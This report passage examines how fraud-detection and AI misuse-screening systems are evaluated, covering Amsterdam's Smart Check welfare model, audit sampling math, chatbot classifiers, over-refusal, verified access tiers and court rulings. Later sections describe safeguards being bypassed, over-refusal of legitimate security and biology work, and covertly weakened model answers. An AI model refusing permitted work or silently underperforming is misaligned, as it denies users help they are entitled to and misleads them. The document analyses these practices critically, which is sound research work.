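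The claim is weaker when a system demands proof of innocence. This demand is easy to meet for a salaried employee, who can send payslips within minutes, but a cleaner with five cash-paying clients may have nothing to send. Incomplete records cause a similar problem, as when the British tax authority treated a missing return flight as a sign of emigration. An evaluator can test for this by taking honest cases with complete records, deleting one item at a time and counting how many more the system flags.

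Suspicion also conflicts with the base rate. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, the best initial guess about any claimant is that she is honest, and an operator needs evidence before accusing her.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that random mistakes would produce similar rates of false positives and misses, so a lopsided pattern means that someone either chose it or never considered it. The imbalance may be justified. Criminal law lets some guilty people go free to protect the innocent, and Cofone and Strandburg think that wrongly refusing food aid to a family that needs it almost certainly harms society more than giving it to one that doesn't. Their point applies to error rates, not raw counts, because when fraud is rare, false positives can outnumber misses even if the two rates are equal.

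Trusting people by default isn't neutral either, because it leaves fraud victims with more of the losses. An operator should be able to justify its default using the base rate and the harm from each kind of error.

### Evaluating a system step by step

The evaluation can start with testers who play evaders. They need a copy of the system, a budget and permission to change tactics after each attempt, because a fixed list of attacks would become outdated, as any test set does. The result should be the average cost of a successful evasion, because a pass or fail would not show the difference between a system that testers can beat for £20 and one that costs them £20,000 to beat.

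Evaluators can measure how much protection secrecy provides by comparing how well two teams evade the system. One team has only public information, and the other also knows the rules and thresholds. An operator that seeks an exemption on the grounds that openness helps evaders could use this test to support its case. Testers may be more or less skilled than real criminals, so the results show what evasion is possible, not how often it happens.

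The evaluator then sends in testers who play innocent people with unusual records. One might have flown out and returned by ferry, and another might have received a large gift from a sister or share an address with a stranger who committed fraud. People whom the system wrongly flagged in the past can suggest cases. The testers should go through the whole process, including the letters, forms and phone lines, because harm often comes from what happens after the flag. Each failure shows the operator something it can fix. But if 20 of 50 testers lose a payment, that doesn't mean 40% of honest claimants would, because the evaluator chose difficult cases.

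The third step is to investigate a random sample of cases that the system didn't flag. Otherwise the operator will learn the truth only about the cases it chose to investigate, which is known as the selective labels problem. In the example of a million claims, the original system missed 4,000 frauds among 935,000 unflagged claims, or 0.43%, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four. Finding four would be consistent with roughly 1,000 to 9,600 missed frauds overall. Finding 43 in a sample of 10,000 would narrow the range to between about 2,900 and 5,400. Nearly everyone in the sample is honest, so the checks should be light and payments should continue.

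The investigators also need to re-examine some flagged cases thoroughly, without knowing what the first reviewers decided. Comparing the model's outputs only with the first reviewers' decisions would count those reviewers' mistakes as correct answers.

### Comparing groups when the data are missing

The fourth step is to break down the results by group, because an overall error rate can hide serious differences between them. Operators often lack the data to do this because privacy law restricts the collection of information about ethnicity, religion and health.

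A Dutch case shows how long a difference can go unnoticed. From 2012 to 2023, the national student finance agency scored more than 350,000 students with a simple rule to help choose which ones to check for wrongly claimed grants. The rule gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those living near their parents. None of these features records ethnicity, but together they led the agency to single out students with a non-European migration background more often. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

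Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested two ways of detecting the problem. The first, used in an earlier audit, relied on grouped figures on migration background from the national statistics office, so the auditors never needed to know any individual student's origins. The second used no ethnic data. Software started with all students in one cluster and repeatedly split the cluster with the most variation in who got a high risk score. It then checked on separate data whether the most affected cluster differed from everyone else.

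That cluster contained more vocational students and more students who lived close to their parents, the same groups that the official figures had shown to be at a disadvantage. Auditors can therefore use the method to decide where to look, but people still have to judge whether a difference is discriminatory. Holstege and colleagues compared how often groups received a high risk score, whether or not the score was right, so their result shows which groups were flagged more often but not how often those flags were wrong.

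### Following each flag to its end

A fair model can still produce unfair penalties if reviewers clear one group more readily than another. The fifth step is to follow cases from the first score through the review, penalty and appeal to the final decision, and compare groups at every stage. The operator should also track how long repayment takes, because a successful appeal helps someone less if they wait a year for their money.

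*Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited a public employment service in this way, using five years of real decisions to examine differences between groups throughout recruitment and over time. The method would transfer easily to adversarial uses, although job matching isn't one. *Applied and Filtered* also notes that few independent evaluations exist of deployed public-sector AI.

Finally, the operator has to repeat the evaluation each time it changes the threshold. A lower threshold brings in people with different records, so earlier results for precision and group differences no longer apply. A change to the surrounding process can matter just as much, as when the British tax authority postponed its payroll check. After a small change, the operator may need to repeat only the affected tests, but it should record why it skipped the others.

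### How many cases are enough

Suppose an auditor examines $n$ random cases and finds no wrongful penalty. The true rate may still be above zero. If a share $p$ of all cases ends in a wrongful penalty, the chance of finding none in the sample is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

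A sample of 300 cases with no wrongful penalties therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the auditor needs 3,000 cases with none. If there is one among the 3,000, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

Small groups need their own samples. A group that makes up 2% of claimants would contribute only about 60 cases to a random sample of 3,000, and finding no errors in those cases would only put an upper bound of 5% on the group's error rate. An auditor who wants the same 0.1% bound for each of ten groups needs 30,000 cases.

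Even a rate of 0.1% allows for 1,000 wrongful penalties in a million claims, and if the agency penalised only 2,000 people that year, half of them could be innocent. The auditor should therefore draw a second sample from the people who received penalties. If the auditor checks 300 of those cases and finds no errors, probably no more than about 1% of penalties are wrong.

The calculation assumes that the auditor picks cases at random and can recognise a wrongful penalty. If an agency chooses the files, or if the files contain only the evidence against the claimant, a larger sample won't help.

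### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, more thoroughly than most operators do, and gave outsiders enough material to check its work. The city began designing the model in 2019 and abandoned it four years later, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center republished.

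Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but intruded on all of them. Caseworkers later decided which applications looked suspicious and sent those to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworkers' first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It screened for incorrect applications, whether caused by fraud or by mistake.

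According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city's main stated aim was to keep applicants out of debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and prevent up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how each factor affects a score. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the team tried to avoid factors that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether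 the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, did not. Even after its objections led the city to remove age and some other factors, the Participation Council called in March 2022 for the project to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate.

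The city first tested the model for bias on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The team ran the same tests on its caseworkers, which few operators do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

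Whether a model counts as biased can depend on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone in the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of everyone in the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (share of innocent applicants flagged) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
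| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures also imply that investigators judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data to deserve investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally can't equalise every measure. For example, if a model caught half of the problem cases and flagged 30% of the innocent ones in each group, about 29% of its non-Dutch flags and 40% of its Dutch flags would be wrong.

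Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were innocent, so if the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still face a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. The false positive rate is a better measure of how a system treats innocent people.

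The team tried to correct the bias by reweighting past cases in the training data. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality whose cases had deserved investigation and to other applicants whose cases hadn't, and less weight to the rest. This largely removed the difference in wrongful flags between nationalities. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women.

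In 2023 Amsterdam piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mainly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the chance that an investigation would find a problem. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Part of the failure was predictable from the training data. More than half of the past investigations had found an application that deserved scrutiny, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of new applications were problematic, and the two sets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low, which the city could have corrected easily.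 The reversed bias is harder to explain, because the team had reweighted the data only by nationality, yet the difference between men and women reversed too.

The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. If caseworkers didn't, no one could compare the two methods directly, and a change in who was applying could have affected the results.

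The size of the pilot may explain the disagreement about bias. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but chance could plausibly produce that gap. The 95% confidence interval for the women's rate minus the men's runs from −0.9 to +5.3 percentage points, so a pilot of this size couldn't establish which group the model treated worse.

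### Why the city stopped, and what people concluded

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias no one had tried to correct systematically. The last two points are good reasons to compare any model with the process it would replace, but they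 don't show that Smart Check was better, since the pilot produced no clear improvement to weigh against its risks.

De Zwart thought the project was wrong in principle. He told the council that the model had an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the caseworkers' decisions were discriminatory too, and said the council had always said so.

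In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argued that people can establish discrimination only after it has happened, and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. Amsterdam's trial run on old applications partly answers her first point, because it exposed a serious bias before the model affected anyone. But it didn't predict how the reweighted model would behave in the pilot.

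Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI again to evaluate welfare applicants. By then the city had also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers and postponed it several times.

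## Language models that screen their own users for misuse

Unlike Amsterdam's welfare model, which assessed applicants for the city, a chatbot's misuse filter assesses the provider's own customers. The same company therefore has to help a user and judge whether that user is dangerous. Providers screen most heavily in cybersecurity and biology, where a professional and an attacker can ask the same question. For example, a hospital's security engineer and an extortionist might both ask how someone could exploit a flaw in the hospital's software.

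### How providers screen requests

Providers train the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. They then add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor the conversation. One classifier might check the user's request, another the model's answer, and a third both together. If a classifier flags something, the provider can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model. Providers also look for patterns across an account, which can lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban.

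Anthropic used most of these methods when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. Everyone else got Fable 5, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice.

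SC Media reported that the cybersecurity check has two stages. The first looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the first stage flags. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

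OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also acts against whole accounts. Its *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may revoke a customer's access to its most cyber-capable models for seven days when the customer's traffic crosses a threshold of suspicious activity. Many of these customers are companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. If a company hasn't given OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, one user's requests can make the whole company lose access. A customer who thinks the restriction is a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner.

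### What the published figures count

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it isn't a false positive rate. It would be close to that rate if nearly all sessions came from innocent people, but less so if automated distillation made up much of the traffic.

Anthropic also defines a false positive more narrowly than this report does. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the term only for flags on content outside the classifier's intended scope. That scope includes dual-use research, which could help either medicine or weapons development. If a vaccine researcher asks about a virus and gets the weaker model, the classifier has worked as intended, even though she has done nothing wrong.

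The narrow definition may explain why Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists biology among the categories with few false positives even though the company's help page advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. To deter large-scale attempts to defeat the safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests in these categories even when it refuses them before the model produces any output. At Fable 5's launch price, a researcher who submitted 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of laboratory notes would pay $1 for a refusal.

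Other figures show improvement but give no starting rate, so readers can't work out how many innocent users are still blocked. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Silicon Canals reported that the model couldn't explain what a prion (a misfolded protein that causes disease) is without switching to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic said an update had cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) then reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

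*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reported a much lower refusal rate, about 0.05% of production traffic, for an earlier Anthropic system. That figure predates Fable 5's much broader restrictions, so it doesn't describe what users experience now.

### Rare misuse and severe harm

Misuse filters have the same base-rate problem as fraud detectors, and it gets worse as misuse gets rarer. Suppose one session in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and a classifier catches 95% of those attempts but flags 1% of innocent sessions. In ten million sessions, it would catch 95 of the 100 attempts and flag about 100,000 innocent sessions, so more than 99.9% of its flags would be wrong.

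These false flags may still be worth accepting. If a weaker answer costs an innocent user $2 in lost time, the false flags cost about $200,000 in total, or $2,100 for each attempt stopped. A single ransomware attack can do far more damage, and a biological weapon could kill many people. But the provider should count only the extra harm that the stronger model would have made possible, because an attacker can still use the weaker model and the internet.

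The case for screening gets weaker as the classifier gets broader. Suppose a broader classifier stops 98 attempts instead of 95 but flags 5% of innocent sessions instead of 1%. It stops three more attempts but produces 400,000 more false flags, which costs about $267,000 per extra attempt stopped. That might be reasonable for biological weapons but excessive for minor hacking. A provider that considered only the worst possible outcome could justify blocking an entire subject, so it also needs evidence of how many more attempts each expansion stops.

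Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin". The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. One advantage is that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only the harmless requests in the margin.

Anthropic argues that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous biology work as ordinary research, with potentially catastrophic results. It adds that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it took several weeks and removed most of the biology blocks, and Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. Many of the early mistakes therefore resulted from launching sooner, and safety did not require them. The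 earlier launch benefited both Anthropic and users in other fields.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and they measure it with requests that look dangerous but aren't. XSTest, a test set that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 such prompts written by hand. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The set also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

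OR-Bench, from 2024, is a larger set of 80,000 such prompts. A language model rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones that still look alarming, and other models checked that the results were safe. The labels therefore depend on those models' judgement.

Both tests are useful for finding models that react to alarming words, but less useful for professional security work. A request to exploit a flaw may be lawful or criminal depending on who owns the system and whether the owner has agreed, so no one can label it harmless from its wording alone. A better test would use real tasks from professionals whose authorisation the testers had confirmed, along with similar tasks from people without authorisation.

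OpenAI says its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and that its GPT-5.6 Sol model refuses some requests even without those safeguards, such as requests to test the security of live systems. As part of its work on verified users, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often and measured the reduction. Fewer refusals are an improvement only if the extra answers go to people doing authorised work, which depends on how well OpenAI vets those users.

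Providers could also have experts review a random sample of flagged conversations from their own traffic to measure how many were flagged by mistake. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 and Mythos 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Users would learn much more from results published by category, with separate figures for professional dual-use work, than from an average across sessions.

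### Security researchers and verified access

An average trigger rate understates the burden on people who work in the restricted fields. *Claude Fable 5*, published by the security company CovertSwarm, says that a 5% trigger rate is almost invisible to most office workers, but for security staff "that 5% is the job". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine incident response and forensic tasks to the weaker model.

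Users had made similar complaints about earlier models. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude had blocked researchers partway through their work. Once something in a conversation triggered the safeguards, even a simple follow-up could fail, and researchers had to start again. That same month, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described dozens of reported false positives in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These complaints can't establish an error rate, but Anthropic tells users on its help page to expect frequent switches during routine security tasks.

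Both companies respond by relaxing safeguards for people they have vetted. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as Daybreak. Its Blue tier removes the system-level safeguards that block some defensive work. The Red tier gives access to specialist models and requires separate approval.

Anthropic has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

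| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

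Verification can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter calls the original block correct, but it also suggests, based on early approvals, that Anthropic favoured people with a public record, such as published research, conference talks or credit for discovering vulnerabilities.

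That kind of evidence is sensible, but some applicants can provide it more easily than others. A freelance penetration tester who applies as an individual can't get OpenAI's Red Team Access, however skilled or honest. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Besides identity and risk, OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so an honest applicant could be turned down because their work would contribute too little.

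Approved members can still be blocked by mistake. Fintable (2026) reproduces an Anthropic email that offers them a form for reporting suspected false positives, after which staff review the specific block. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. The company can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Appeals for everyone else

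Users without verified access have weaker remedies for a single refusal. They can send feedback, reword the request or use another model. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells people to contact support if the company repeatedly blocks clearly harmless work. It also says that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. An earlier version of the guidance warned that feedback doesn't immediately lift checks on an account.

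Users can appeal when Anthropic bans them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that from July to December 2025 the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the appeals and 0.12% of the bans. These figures cover every kind of ban, including those for using Claude from an unsupported country. Many wrongly banned people may never have appealed, so the figures don't show that 99.9% of bans were correct.

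### Refusal, transfer and silence

An open refusal is honest because the user knows that the provider has withheld help and can look for it elsewhere. Developers who use Anthropic's models through its API usually also learn the general category of the refusal, such as cyber or biology. An innocent user can then report the kind of mistake without learning exactly what triggered the classifier.

Transferring a user to another model is also honest if the person relying on the answer is told about it. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Users can switch back, or turn off automatic transfers so that the conversation pauses instead. Most people would probably prefer a weaker answer to none, but a security engineer may want to know that an answer is weaker before trusting it.

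The notice is less reliable in products that other companies build on Anthropic's models. If a developer turns on automatic transfers, requests that follow a flagged one may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. The answers to those later requests have no marker showing the switch, although the technical data still names the model. The developer's customers will learn of the switch only if the developer tells them.

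Anthropic originally placed hidden limits on Fable 5's help with building advanced language models, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes from the system card, the safety document published with the model. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. According to Ready, a software developer, the possible methods included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations. Ready had trained ranking software for a small travel app and worried that the safeguard might affect similar work.

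Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers and former employees criticised the limits within hours. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. It now lists AI development among the categories subject to refusals and announced transfers.

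The argument for silence is that a notice gives an attacker feedback. An attacker who sees a refusal learns that the provider has detected the request and can then change tactics, while one who gets a poor answer without notice may waste days on it. That delay could protect the public if the attacker were building a weapon.

Deliberately weakening answers to suspected misusers can also waste days of an innocent user's time. mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that people can recover from a mistaken refusal they can see, but they can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from a hard problem or a badly written prompt. They may build software on the bad answer or abandon a good idea. They also can't report the mistake, so the provider loses the evidence it needs to correct its classifier.

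Making a model's answers worse without telling the user is also a poor defence against the most capable opponents. A rival AI laboratory could test the model on problems with known solutions and notice the decline, while a small developer would have little reason to check. Anthropic was already announcing its blocks in cybersecurity and biology, where it feared the gravest harm, so it is hard to argue that AI development needed more secrecy.

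A provider that presents a deliberately weakened answer as the model's normal work deceives the user, as a bank does when it blames a blocked payment on a technical fault. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden limits plausibly conflicted with Claude's constitution, which commits the model to help as well as it can or make clear where it falls short. It is also unclear whose interests the safeguard served. The system card cited recent models' ability to speed up their own development, which is a risk to the public, but Anthropic's guide for developers describes the category as help with competing models, which its commercial terms restrict.

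For a time, OpenAI's tools also switched models without notifying users. In a February 2026 forum thread, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a user posted logs in which the older model had answered requests meant for the newer one. In another thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted a message from OpenAI saying it planned to notify people when its cybersecurity checks rerouted them. By April, Vaughan had described such a notice. OpenAI seems to have lacked a notification feature rather than had a policy of concealment, but users still relied on the wrong model.

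### Legal duties and outside checks

Misuse filters mostly fall outside the AI laws described earlier, so they don't need an exemption. The EU's AI Act doesn't list them as a high-risk use. It does require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which encourages screening, but it doesn't require them to count the legitimate requests that screening blocks. Colorado's exclusion for cybersecurity technology would matter only if refusing a chatbot request counted as a consequential decision, and normally it wouldn't. California's rules cover decisions in areas such as lending and employment, not access to a chatbot.

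Content moderation law applies to some of these services. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users reasons when they remove content or suspend accounts for rule violations. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai, its chat service, fall within the Act. Refusing to answer in a private conversation seems closer to declining to provide a service than to removing a user's post. EU data protection law might help someone whose livelihood depended on an account that the provider suspended without human involvement.

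Outside testers focus on whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards. Before launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty and gave the UK's AI Security Institute a short period to test Fable 5. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that access was restored about two weeks later, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed this.

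Anthropic says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. To satisfy the government, it still trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

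The government's intervention therefore reduced one kind of error by increasing the other, and nobody outside Anthropic was responsible for counting the second kind. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate bypasses. Their draft rates each bypass by how much capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack and how easily others could discover it. None of these criteria measures how much legitimate work a fix would block.

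## Oversight when a system cannot be fully public

An outsider can count an operator's wrongful flags without telling evaders how to get past the system. If a bank hides its fraud rules from customers, thieves can't easily learn them. Hiding the rules from the regulator too adds little protection and leaves nobody independent to check whether they work. Operators often cite the risk of evasion to justify secrecy that ends up applying to everyone.

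### Who may see what

Cofone and Strandburg distinguish three audiences for information about a system: the people it assesses, who might game it; competitors, who might copy it; and the public, on whose behalf the operator acts. They consider publication the best form of accountability, but would reserve some details for auditors, expert agencies and courts because fraudsters and competitors can also read what is published.

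One proposal is to disclose information in stages. The operator first publishes how the system's errors divide between false positives and misses and among groups of people, and explains how it estimated these figures. It also publishes how often each group gets each outcome. If the figures look suspicious, the operator has to justify them. If it can't, a regulator or court can order it to disclose more, either publicly or in confidence.

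Some other facts are usually safe to publish from the start, including the system's purpose, where its training data came from, how well the data represent the population, and how the operator will monitor and update the model. Exact weights and thresholds should stay confidential only where people could use them for harmful gaming, which requires all four conditions described earlier.

General descriptions can be safe to publish but too vague to be useful. The DWP record for the Universal Credit advances model describes its inputs as "features using claim characteristics", which could cover almost any information about a claim. The department also withheld its answer on how complete and representative the data are, although Cofone and Strandburg consider that kind of information safe to disclose.

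Cofone and Strandburg argue that an operator that can't even estimate an important system's error rates has failed a minimum standard, and that lawmakers might reasonably ban the system until the operator can. Outcomes by group are easier to count than errors, because nobody has to know which flags were correct.

### When unequal errors call for an explanation

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claims, 80,000 from long-settled residents and 20,000 from recent arrivals. In each group, 2% of claims are fraudulent.

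| | Settled residents | Recent arrivals | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 78,400 | 19,600 | 98,000 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 8% | 3.2% |
| Honest claims flagged | 1,568 | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| Share of fraud missed | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| Frauds missed | 480 | 40 | 520 |

Recent arrivals make a fifth of the claims but receive half of the wrongful flags, a disparity that the overall false positive rate of 3.2% doesn't show. Cofone and Strandburg treat such a difference between groups as a strong sign that the operator's choices don't serve the public, and would presume that the operator must disclose more unless it can justify the difference. They compare it to COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants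 wouldn't.

The agency can't blame higher fraud among recent arrivals, because the fraud rates are equal. It might explain that recent arrivals have short employment records, which raise their scores. An inspector could then test a version of the model that ignores record length. Suppose this lowers the false positive rate for recent arrivals from 8% to 3% and raises the share of fraud missed from 10% to 15%. The change would spare 980 honest people and let 20 more frauds through. To justify keeping the old version, the agency would have to argue that missing one fraud is worse than wrongly flagging 49 people. That might be true if a flag led to a two-minute phone call, but probably not if it stopped someone's income.

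The public can follow this argument without learning the agency's threshold. Cofone and Strandburg go further and say that error profiles pose no threat of gaming. That is true of false positive rates, but fraudsters could also learn from the table that they are three times as likely to escape detection if they pose as settled residents. Where people can fake membership of a group, the operator could publish the false positive rates and give each group's miss rates only to an inspector.

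The figures also need independent checks, based partly on randomly chosen cases.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. It could link 17 categories of data, including people's work, debts, housing and benefits, and produce reports on people worth investigating. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people they were the subject of a report.

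Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim and new technology as a way to pursue it, but objected that neither the court nor anyone affected could check how the system worked. The government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and the court couldn't tell without seeing the model whether the government had dealt with the risk of discrimination.

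The judgment counted secrecy against the government, which couldn't rely on safeguards that nobody could verify. The government stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal. The ruling struck down one law but didn't ban linking data. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies and some private ones share data to fight crime and fraud.

### The EU ruling on passenger data

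EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking details to national police units. The units check these against databases of wanted people and against criteria meant to identify unknown terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the law. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld it, but only if it is interpreted much more narrowly.

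The court held that the law's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the criteria's weighting, without human intervention and review. It added that an opaque system could make it impossible to understand why a passenger had been flagged, which would deprive the passenger of an effective remedy. The restriction doesn't clearly cover a model that staff train once, examine and then leave unchanged. The ruling also applies to this particular law and isn't a general ban on machine learning in policing.

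The court required staff to review every match individually, following clear and objective rules, before acting on it. It cited figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers rejected the automated match for at least five of every six people flagged, so the system's precision before review was at most about 17%.

The court also required a form of staged disclosure. While the authorities are handling a case, the passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to sue, but the authorities don't have to reveal the criteria themselves. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless that would threaten national security. This is better than a choice between secrecy and publication, because the need for information grows as a case becomes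 more serious.

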